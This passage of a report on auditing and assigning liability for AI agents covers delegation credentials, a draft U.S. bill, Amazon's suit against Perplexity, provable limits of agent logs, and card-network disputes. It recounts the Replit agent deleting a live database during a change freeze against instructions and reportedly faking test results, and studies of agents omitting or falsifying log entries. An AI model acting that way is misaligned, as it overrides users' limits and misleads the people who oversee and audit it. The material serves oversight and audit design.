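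Credentials become more useful, and harder to design, when authority passes through several agents. Suppose a user asks a planning agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon, with a hotel costing no more than $500. The planning agent hires a booking agent from another company, which reserves a nonrefundable room for $650. Either agent could have caused the $150 excess.

To locate the error, an arbiter needs records of three steps. The first is the user's grant to the planning agent, including the cap and any permission to involve other agents. The second is the planning agent's delegation to the booking agent, including the limit it passed on. The third is the booking agent's order to the hotel. Each later record should refer to the one before it, for instance by its hash, because the booking agent may be handling thousands of trips and the arbiter must match the order to the right grant.

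| Limit the planning agent passed on | Where the excess arose |
|---|---|
| $500 | With the booking agent, which ignored its limit |
| $700 | With the planning agent, which passed on more than it had; the booking agent followed its instructions |
| None | With the planning agent, unless the booking agent had also received the user's grant |
| No record survives | The other two records prove the overspending but can't place it |

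Good credentials could prevent the $700 case. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of recent designs, describes cryptographic attenuation, which ensures that when an agent passes on its permissions, the new credential can only keep or narrow the existing limits. A $700 delegation under a $500 grant would fail as soon as anyone checked it.

Attenuation doesn't cap the total across credentials, however. Suppose the user allows $800 for the whole trip, and the planning agent hires one agent for flights and another for the hotel, each with a $500 limit. Both limits are below $800, so both credentials are valid. If each agent spends $450, the trip costs $900, but neither agent has exceeded its limit. Attenuation ensures that each limit is no higher than the user's cap, but the user needs the limits to add up to no more than the cap, or a running total of actual spending.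 *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a session's history and budget and can refuse a combination of actions that would be acceptable separately.

Revoking a single delegation raises a similar problem. VERA, another system in the review, lets someone do this while a shared agent stays available through any other valid route. If two colleagues both use the booking agent and one of them withdraws, the agent can go on working for the other. An arbiter therefore learns very little from the fact that the agent had valid access that afternoon. The access may have come from the wrong colleague, so the order has to identify the route it used.

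These records are hardest to get when the agents belong to different companies. According to *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), existing mechanisms were designed for one organization and a small number of steps, and they don't adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. If a platform reuses an old agent's identifier, a booking the old agent made in March could also look like the work of an agent created in June. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic employee that builds on AIMS, would give each agent an identifier that the platform can never reassign.

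Agency law requires less proof, at least from the user. Under the Restatement, a subagent is someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the rule applied to the Lisbon booking, the user could complain to the planning agent's provider with only proof of the $500 grant and the $650 charge. The record of what passed between the two companies would matter when that provider tried to recover its loss from the other company. This arrangement is sensible because the companies can preserve that record, while the user will rarely see it.

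The rule would have to apply to the two companies rather than their software, and the planning company would have to be the user's agent, which that company's terms of service may deny. If the user had signed up with the booking company separately, the booking company might be the user's own agent, and the planning company would not automatically be responsible for what it did.

An agent also needs authority to appoint a subagent. Custom can supply that authority. For example, a user who asks an agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon probably expects it to use a booking service, but may not expect an agent with access to their medical records to share them with another company.

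### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 5051, would turn several of these expectations into federal duties. Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. The Senate's record from late July lists no other sponsor. If the bill has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

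The provisions described here come from the U.S. Senate discussion draft, and the introduced bill may differ in places. The draft covers "custodial user agents", software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform, within limits and subject to revocation. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. Users would have the right to appoint such an agent to shop, post or change settings for them, on the same terms as if they were acting themselves.

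The agent could not act in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". This goes further than the limits of actual authority, which don't include wishes the user never expressed. The office manager could object to the overnight charge for toner, and Goodwin's traveler could object to the one-hour layover, even if they hadn't ruled these out beforehand. The agent would also have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. Providers could not use their terms of service to waive these duties, even with the user's consent.

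Users could ask to see the real-time records that the agent would have to keep. They could also tell it to delete records, which protects their privacy but could destroy the evidence for a later complaint.

The draft is stricter than agency law about chains of agents. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and custom would not be enough. The second agent would owe the same duties as the first. The planning agent would break this rule if it hired the booking agent without asking the user, even if the room cost $450.

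NIST would have 180 days to settle on standards for delegation. These would have to cover limited and revocable credentials, verification of an agent's identity and registration, real-time revocation, and auditable records. AIMS is an obvious candidate for meeting some of these requirements, although the draft doesn't name it.

The duties and enforcement provisions do not specify who would bear the extra $150 for the hotel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices, and it would count each affected user separately when setting fines. A provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, but the draft attributes violations to the provider only when they form a pattern or practice, which a single overpriced hotel room does not. In an ordinary lawsuit, the user might still cite the act's duties as evidence of how careful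 the provider should have been.

### The user's permission and the platform's

Even a perfect credential from the user doesn't oblige a store to give the agent access. Before Perplexity released its AI browser, Comet, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray. People who asked Comet's assistant to shop on Amazon had given it their permission, but Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well.

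An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to support Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let a platform revoke a third party's access even though users had voluntarily given the third party their passwords. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the district court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. The district court granted the injunction, which the Ninth Circuit vacated in August 2026.

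The appeal depended on which computers had communicated with each other. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Because the court treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's computers, it did not have to decide whether a user's permission can override a platform's refusal.

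The ruling may not protect an agent that contacts the shop from its provider's servers. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ, in which the hacking law did not stop hiQ from collecting public profiles. LinkedIn later won on breach of contract, and the case ended with a consent judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but the ruling stood. By September 21, Amazon had taken Perplexity back to court, accusing it of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the accusation is about which computers contacted Amazon's, it challenges the fact on which Perplexity won.

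In a dispute over a purchase, an arbiter should consider the shop's permission for agents to buy there separately from the user's permission for the agent to make the purchase. If a user's agent buys a $45 shirt from a shop that bans agents, the user may have broken the shop's terms, but the agent could still have had the user's full authority to buy the shirt. Likewise, a shop's policy of allowing agents doesn't show that this user allowed this agent to spend $45.

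### Objections to identifying agents

Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from its store, according to Constantin. This illustrates the main objection to agent credentials, that a shop that can recognize an agent can also refuse it. That risk gave Perplexity a good commercial reason not to label its assistant. A large platform could use credentials to exclude rivals of its own shopping assistant while claiming to protect its customers. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in the case that users operate the tool themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

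Warner's U.S. Senate discussion draft offers a partial answer. It would require large platforms to admit registered agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the agent's provider would have time to fix the problem and a right to appeal. If a platform gave its own agent special access, competitors could demand equivalent access.

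But registration is also a barrier, because the draft counts a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider. A hobbyist with a homemade shopping script would have to register with the FTC before using these interfaces. The FTC may allow registration by self-attestation, which would reduce the burden but also make registration weaker evidence about the agent.

South and colleagues reply instead that sites without a way to recognize legitimate agents tend to block all of them. Sites that want to admit only real people could make exceptions for agents with credentials tying them to a verified person. This argument is persuasive for a forum or social network that has no particular interest in turning agents away, but less so for a shop that wants customers to see its advertisements.

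The privacy objection is that a credential that helps an arbiter can also be used to track people. An OpenID provider that validates a token at every shop can learn where the user's agent goes, and shops that receive the same identifier can combine their records. The summary of the agent's goal may reveal even more. For example, a pharmacy could learn that its customer's agent is also looking for a divorce lawyer, which it has no need to know.

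South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that support selective disclosure and can be presented by an agent without involving a central provider each time. They concede that these need more work to handle revocation and renewal as well as OpenID Connect does. Kasselman and colleagues recommend limiting each token to one service and, where possible, using tokens that can be interpreted only by querying the authorization server. They also advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself.

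These measures can make it harder for an arbiter to follow one agent across several companies. As a compromise, each shop can be shown a different identifier for the same agent, while the issuer keeps the list that connects them. OpenID Connect already permits this for users. The shops then can't combine their records by themselves, but an arbiter can ask the issuer to connect the entries relevant to a dispute. This works only if the issuer keeps the list long enough and will hand over the relevant part. If the issuer is also the agent provider whose conduct is in question, the user depends on the company they are accusing for this evidence.

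## Requiring records the operator does not write

A user who accuses an agent provider often has to rely on evidence the provider wrote. Supporters of independent records want someone else to record every important action too, so that an arbiter can compare the two accounts. Zhao and colleagues make a detailed case for this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026). They argue that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim names its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. Their main example is an email, which involves no shop or bank that would routinely keep its own record.

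### From a statement to an auditable claim

A firm says of its document agent that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this as it stands, because the firm hasn't said what counts as approval, which months it means or where to look for proof. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
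- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

This approach is adapted from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Before accepting a job under that standard, an accountant asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence will be available. Setting the rule first also stops either side from choosing a test after seeing who would pass it.

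The firm's statement then becomes the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a person to approve a grant for the particular recipient and attachment before the email is sent. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient. The new claim is noticeably weaker than the original because it doesn't cover emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents at once.

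The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

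### Five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues constructed the records in this case for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but does not show how often real firms could produce such records. In the case, the agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs every external delivery and computes the hash of each attachment.

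In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it doesn't record any emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

In state B, three records about one email contain the same recipient and hash. The server logged the user's approval of a grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery one second after that. This email met P-7, but the claim as a whole also requires a matching grant for every other delivery.

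State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under the user's account, and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log contains no grant covering the email. If that log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one, the email violated P-7, which contradicts the claim about March even if every other email complied.

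In state D, the agent's entry for another email lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. Someone may have approved a grant that the firm then lost, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

A lost hour can also affect the verdict on a later email. P-7 requires only that the grant still be valid when the agent sends the email, so someone may have approved the email days earlier. If the server had lost an hour of the log from before the press email, that hour might have contained the grant, and the auditor could no longer call the claim contradicted. Grants that expire within minutes would reduce this risk, because the auditor would need a complete log only for the few minutes before the email.

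In state E, the agent's log passes every signature and hash check but lists only three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The extra email could have come from a person using that account, or from the agent by a route that bypasses its log. It is also possible that the log simply lost an entry. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the verdict on it is still undecidable until another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

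### A confirmation is not a grant

The verdict on the press email depends on the difference between a confirmation in the agent's interface and a grant from the authorization server. The agent's own software wrote the confirmation, and could have logged a click that never happened if it malfunctioned. The confirmation also contains only a name and a time, so it doesn't show which recipient and attachment were on the screen.

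The July text of the AIMS draft, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), makes the same distinction, so an agent should turn such a click into a request to the authorization server. The server could then send the user a phone notification and record the answer, without the agent handling the user's credentials. The draft notes that the existing protocol for this suits requests that an application makes at the start, and that mid-task approvals may need more design work.

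This distinction settles whether the email met P-7, but not whether the agent had legal authority. Under the Restatement, a user can give actual authority through any words or conduct, so a genuine click on "send" could be enough. The firm would then have broken its own policy while the agent stayed within its authority. Without the grant, the firm would still be in a weaker position in a dispute, because its only evidence that anyone clicked would be the agent's own report. Neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood.

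### The proofs

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to prove when records can and can't settle a claim. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. If such a writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the model assumes that the account's holder gave it.

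These assumptions are easier to accept in an internal audit than in a dispute with an outsider. The gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent, although other teams run them. A client who accuses the firm of leaking a document could fairly object that the firm controls all three records. The recipient's mail server would be a better source in that dispute.

In the model, a "world" is one complete history of the period, including its records. A rule is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose that in each of two worlds, the agent sends emails *a* and *b* with valid grants and logs them. In the second world, it also sends email *c* without a grant and does not log it. Someone who reads only the log sees the same entries in both worlds.

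If two worlds produce the same records but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable". This lemma holds because the rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

One exception is enough to contradict the claim. Suppose the records show an email in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. The email must exist, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party doesn't invent actions. Any grant for it would be in the log, which the audited party can't alter. The claim is therefore false in every world consistent with those records.

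The first corollary, on coverage, is that a sound rule can never return "supported" if a violating action could always occur without changing the independent records. If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have sent one additional, violating email and left it out of its log. The records would be the same but the claim would be false, so by the lemma the rule must return "undecidable".

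The second corollary concerns approval of an action's arguments, such as an email's recipient and attachment. If the policy requires a person to approve these details and the independent records don't show that approval, a sound rule can't return "supported". The proof starts with a world in which the person did approve and changes only that fact. The independent records can stay the same because they never showed the approval, and the agent's own records can stay the same too, so the lemma applies again. A server log showing that the user approved "sending email" would therefore not be enough under P-7.

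The third corollary proves that integrity doesn't guarantee completeness. Omitting an email changes none of the entries the audited party submits, so the signatures, hash chain and any outside checkpoint remain valid whether or not the agent sent the email. The first corollary then rules out "supported".

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a hash chain over an agent program's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and falsehoods, while a log outside the program exposed all 28. Records can also lose information without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected some of the model's replies during 19 of 28 ordinary runs and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. The rejected actions never ran, but an arbiter would not have learned from the log that the agent had tried to take them.

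The results explain why a claim of perfect compliance is easier to disprove than to prove. A single email sent without a grant disproves it. Proving it requires ruling out unlogged emails, which takes a record that would have shown them if they had been sent. Even independent coverage may not be enough, for instance if the agent can send mail without going through the gateway.

If a client complains only about the press email, the firm needs an independent record of a grant for that email. It doesn't have to prove that every other email in March complied. Coverage matters when the client asks what else the agent sent, or when the firm argues that its system never sends anything without approval.

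Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### What a record should contain

Three proposals indicate what an independent writer would record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system in which one layer decides whether an agent may act and four others enforce the decision on the network, identities, devices and data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes logging each action in eight fields. The AIMS draft sets a minimum of seven items for any audit log.

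| Question | Five-plane evidence record | Agent Flight Recorder | AIMS minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the agent its authority? | The full chain of delegation | The agent that delegated the task, and the scope it passed on | The agent, and the user if there is one |
| What did the agent ask to do? | No separate field | The tool and its arguments | The tool or resource and the action, without the arguments |
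| What did the system decide, and why? | The decision and the policy clauses behind it | The result of each check and the policy version | The decision and the risk assessment behind it |
| Did a person approve? | No separate field | Who approved, when, and the prompt they saw | No separate field |
| What happened next? | Whether each layer enforced the decision | The exact command and its effects | Any later revocation or corrective step |

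None of these formats has a field for the user's original instruction, which is where agency law starts. In the dispute over the shirt, all three could record the purchase in detail and still leave out "do not buy". An operator who adopts one of them should also preserve the conversation.

The AIMS minimum is weakest in what it requires about the action itself. An operator could satisfy it by recording that the agent had permission to send an email at 3:40, without recording the recipient. Zhao and colleagues propose adding the action's arguments, which the security group OWASP already advises operators to log. An individual proposal submitted to the IETF would create two signed records, one committing to the exact request the server authorized and another containing the hash of the request the agent sent. An arbiter could then detect any difference between the two requests.

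The five-plane record is stronger on delegation and reasons. Tallam wants an arbiter to be able to rerun a decision and get the same result. But the decision can depend on what happened earlier in the session, and the record has no part for that history or for the proposed action, so an arbiter would need to find both elsewhere. Tallam also requires records to distinguish a missing entry from evidence that nothing happened, and state D depends on that distinction.

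Agent Flight Recorder has the most useful fields for a dispute over authority. In a simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just the relevant entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's private reasoning, partly because its form varies between models. An arbiter loses little from this omission, since the user never saw the reasoning and it may not explain why the agent acted.

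They also tested how well each protection detects tampering. A simple hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contains its hash. Committing to each batch of 100 entries fixed this. But an operator could still keep two valid versions of the log and show them to different auditors. The recorder prevents that by publishing a hash of each batch on a public blockchain.

The recorder is not designed to guarantee a complete log, and actions that bypass it will not appear there. The five-plane system has a similar weakness in a dispute with its operator, because the operator's own decision-making layer signs the record and the operator chooses where to store it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen existing agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software.

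### The database deletion

A dispute from July 2025 shows how little evidence an outsider may have. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while a freeze on changes was in force.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a Register article in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes a more specific directive, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", from screenshots in which the agent admitted disregarding it. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

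He had built the app entirely on Replit, using its database as well as its agent, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit therefore controlled almost every original record.

| Record | Who wrote it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Lemkin and the agent, on Replit's platform | The instructions and any approval |
| The agent's apology | The agent, after the deletion | What the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it |
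| Checkpoints of the project | Replit's AI tools | Earlier states of the app and database |
| Posts and screenshots on X | Lemkin | The parts of the conversation he chose to publish |
| A public statement | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad | Replit's admission that its agent deleted the data |

The agent's apology attracted the most attention but is weak evidence. The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and run commands without authorization, but Tom's Hardware notes that he was probing it for reasons at the time. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly produced false test results too. That would violate the assumption in Zhao and colleagues' model that an audited party never records something that didn't happen.

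Masad's statement is much better evidence, because Replit had no reason to admit to a deletion that its agent hadn't carried out. The statement makes an independent record of the deletion almost unnecessary. Whether Lemkin approved the deletion is a separate question. In the posts that Fortune and The Stack quote, Masad called the deletion unacceptable and didn't suggest that Lemkin had approved it.

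Suppose Replit had instead claimed that Lemkin approved the command. An auditor would then have to determine whether he approved every change to the code and live database between the start of the freeze and the deletion. Under the strict rule, that requires a complete record of approvals written by an independent party. No such record is public, so the verdict on the published evidence alone would be undecidable. A real arbiter who saw the conversation could still find for Lemkin, since parties often settle facts by admission or ordinary inference.

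Agent Flight Recorder would have helped, because it records the command, any approval, and whether the agent was working in a test or live environment. If Replit had kept such a log, an empty approval field would be more persuasive against Replit than a recorded approval would be in its favor, because Replit would have written the log itself. A database hosted by another company could have provided a second record of the deletion, though not of Lemkin's instructions.

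Restoring the data also put the evidence at risk. According to Replit documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback reverts the conversation as well as the database. Replit's later documentation says users can move forward again to later checkpoints, unless new changes have put those checkpoints on a separate branch. A user in Lemkin's position should export the conversation before restoring anything.

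Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. SaaStr reports that the new system restricts the agent to the test database by default, and Replit's current documentation describes the same arrangement. This makes a repeat much less likely, but it doesn't give users a record outside Replit's control.

### Cost, privacy and missing gateways

Recording events independently takes little time and storage, but the cost of publishing hashes of the records varies widely by network. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. They estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger batches cost less but leave a longer period in which someone could rewrite recent entries. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues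 needed an outside log about 1.08 times the size of the records it was used to check, although their storage method increased that to 2.78 times.

The larger expense is paying people to run a separate system. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, warns that additional signatures and reviews add work, and suggests that small teams use separate keys or an outside auditor instead of new departments. An auditor would cost too much for a $30 shirt, but the shop and the bank already keep independent records of the purchase, so only the instruction still needs one. A provider could email each user a copy of the instruction before the agent starts, which would cost almost nothing.

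Privacy is a more serious objection, because a second record is another place information can leak from. The mail gateway in the example needs to log the recipient and the attachment's hash, but not the attachment. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs and limit who can see them. A hash hides a long document well but does little to hide an email address, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

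Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's details with a separate key derived from a batch key. An operator can then disclose three events out of 1,000 to an auditor without revealing the rest. This works only if the operator cooperates in choosing what to disclose, because anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. To delete an event's details, the operator has to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key, because the operator could otherwise derive the event's key again. Deleting details this way leaves the hash chain intact, but Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it satisfies European data protection law.

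The hardest problem is an action that never reaches the independent writer. An agent on a laptop can delete a local file without sending anything through a gateway. Brömme proposes measuring coverage as

*C* = *M* / *N*,

where *N* is the number of events that should appear in the records and *M* is the number of those that do. In state E, the gateway shows four emails and the agent's log has three, so the log's coverage is 3/4. The calculation is useful only if *N* comes from somewhere other than the log under examination. If the auditor took *N* from the agent's log, coverage would be 3/3 and the missing email would disappear from the calculation. Even a score of 1 doesn't rule out an email that neither system recorded.

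An operator can reduce this gap by making a logging program the agent's only exit from an isolated network. Dai and colleagues tested this setup, and no outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs. They also recorded the processes each agent started. This second record was important because a program that falsifies its log can show the model the same false information. When they built a program that reported failed tests as passed, the log of its conversation with the model contained the false result, but the process record exposed it.

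The company that supplies the underlying model can sometimes provide another record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges and found that every one matched their outside log. A business that builds an agent on another company's model could use such copies in a dispute with a customer. The copies are less independent when the same company supplies both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

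### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these records, but only from certain operators. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys. A July 2026 amendment set these dates.

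An ordinary shopping agent or a coding agent like Replit's would usually fall outside these categories. For agents that are covered, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. Technical standards may supply more detail. In September 2026, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI logging was in its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. As Article 12 stands, an operator could plausibly comply with a log that it alone writes. In a dispute like the one over the press email, the arbiter would then have only the firm's account.

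## Agreeing the forum and the tests in advance

A firm can keep excellent records of what its agent did without knowing who will read them in a dispute or what that person will have to decide. Some lawyers and engineers would have the parties agree on both points, and on which records count, before the agent acts. Card networks have long handled disputes this way, under rules that banks and merchants accept when they join.

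### A black bag instead of a blue one

In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, Visa executive Birwadker imagines asking an AI agent for a blue bag and getting a black one, and wonders how Visa's dispute process would handle it. Suppose the bag cost $80, the agent paid with the customer's Visa card, and the shop sent what the agent had ordered.

The customer complains to the bank that issued the card. Cardholders typically have 120 days to do this, and up to 540 in specified cases, according to Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*. The bank must then decide whether the customer has a right to dispute the charge. A merchant guide that Visa published in June 2024 sorts disputes into fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes, each with numbered conditions. Three of the conditions look possible for the bag:

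| Visa condition | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| 10.4, other fraud in a card-absent purchase | Poorly; the customer sent the agent to buy a bag with this card |
| 13.3, not as described or defective | Poorly; the shop described a black bag and delivered one |
| 13.6, credit not processed | Only if the customer returns the bag and the shop owes a refund |

Suppose the bank files under 13.3 anyway. It sends the dispute to the acquirer, the company that processes the shop's card payments, and the acquirer takes the $80 from the shop's account. The shop can accept the loss or reply with documents. According to Chargeflow, one acquirer, Adyen, allows nine days to reply for payments processed locally in the United States and Canada, and 18 days elsewhere. The shop sends its product page and the order, which both show a black bag.

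According to SeamlessChex, if the customer's bank still disagrees, it has 30 days to begin pre-arbitration, a last attempt to settle the matter between the two sides. After that, Visa can decide the case. The customer is not a party by then and depends on the bank to argue for them.

Mastercard's procedure is similar. It first gives the merchant a chance to refund the customer or send evidence, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026). The formal steps in KYE Protocol's *Mastercard Chargeback Standards* are a chargeback, the merchant's reply with documents, pre-arbitration, and the network's ruling on the documents.

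The shop should win under condition 13.3, because it delivered what it described. The agent provider may hold a signed record that reads "blue", but that record does not affect whether the shop described its bag accurately.

### Evidence rules for human shoppers

The shop would need different evidence if the bank filed under condition 10.4. Visa lets a merchant answer a fraud claim with "compelling evidence" that the same customer has bought from it before without complaint. According to xpate's *Chargeback Reason Codes*, the merchant needs two earlier purchases with the same card details, each more than 120 days older than the dispute, that the bank never reported as fraud. The device or internet address must also match, as must at least one other detail.

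Visa promoted this rule in 2023 as a way to protect small businesses from customers who dispute purchases they really made. The test works well for this because a thief is unlikely to have the customer's phone or home internet connection. But it assumes that if the device is familiar, the customer is the one choosing what to buy.

An agent that runs in the customer's own browser uses the customer's device and IP address whatever it orders. The shop could therefore defeat a complaint about the black bag by proving that the order came from the customer's device, which the customer never denied. If the agent runs on its provider's servers instead, its IP address belongs to a data center and other customers' agents may share it. An honest shop may then find nothing that matches if the customer made the earlier purchases by hand.

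FBT Gibbons describes similar trouble at checkout. Banks look for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm, and may demand a code by text message if they find a data center's internet address instead. The agent can't receive the code, so the payment fails. Authentication also affects who bears the loss, because a merchant is generally protected from fraud disputes if the bank has authenticated the cardholder. Visa offers passkeys, which replace passwords, to link each agent purchase to a verified user and an explicit instruction.

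Card rules also distinguish payments a cardholder starts from payments a merchant starts later with stored card details. FBT Gibbons point out that an agent's purchase fits neither type. The customer is absent, so it isn't clear that the cardholder started the payment. A payment started by the merchant has to trace back to one the customer authenticated earlier, and the customer may never have dealt with the shop the agent chose.

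### What the networks require of agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent purchases to April 18, 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's core rules now require identity verification under its agent specifications and use of the payment token issued for the purpose, in addition to the registration and spending controls that Goodwin describes. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a company newsletter, adds that the rules require "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and the retention of order confirmations for 120 days.

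That retention period is too short. A customer can typically complain as late as the 120th day, so the confirmation could be gone before the shop's nine days to reply are up. Some customers have 540 days to complain. The period is even less suited to the compelling-evidence test, which counts only purchases more than 120 days old. The shop will have its own order records, but the provider's may be the only ones that show which agent placed the order. A careful provider would keep the instruction and the confirmation for at least 540 days, plus the time a dispute takes.

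Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can use the network, and issues tokens that make the agent's purchases traceable. These requirements come from Mastercard's product programs. Mastercard's June rulebook (2026) has chapters on service providers and digital wallets, but none of their headings mentions AI agents. FBT Gibbons likewise found no agent terminology in Mastercard's public processing rules.

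Neither Visa nor Mastercard has published a dispute category for purchases that exceed an agent's instructions. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* reports that Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026 has no reason code for agents, and that Visa still handles cardholders' denials of online purchases under its existing fraud condition. The Green Sheet's *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute* (2026) describes the missing category as disputes in which a customer says "I didn't want that" when nobody stole the card and the merchant made no mistake. The networks may have unpublished rules for these disputes, since Visa omits proprietary and security details from its public rulebook.

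Neither Visa nor Mastercard has publicly shifted liability to agent providers. According to TinyFish, Visa's rules hold cardholders responsible for an agent's purchase as if they had made it themselves. Eco, a payments vendor, says Mastercard's agent service follows the usual rules for payment tokens, under which the card issuer bears fraud losses on a valid token and consumers keep their chargeback rights. Eco cites no rule for this, and a rule about fraud doesn't cover a black bag that the customer's own agent bought.

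The networks could create the missing category fairly easily. The evidence would be the recorded instruction and the order, which Visa already expects somebody to keep. Deciding who pays is harder, because the agent provider isn't a party to a card dispute. But Visa could make providers accept such claims as a condition of registration.

An agent can also take a purchase outside this system by paying another way. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a Coinbase protocol that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually tied to the dollar. x402 has no chargebacks, so a user who allows such payments needs to agree beforehand on another way to resolve disputes.

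### Scope schedules and arbitration clauses

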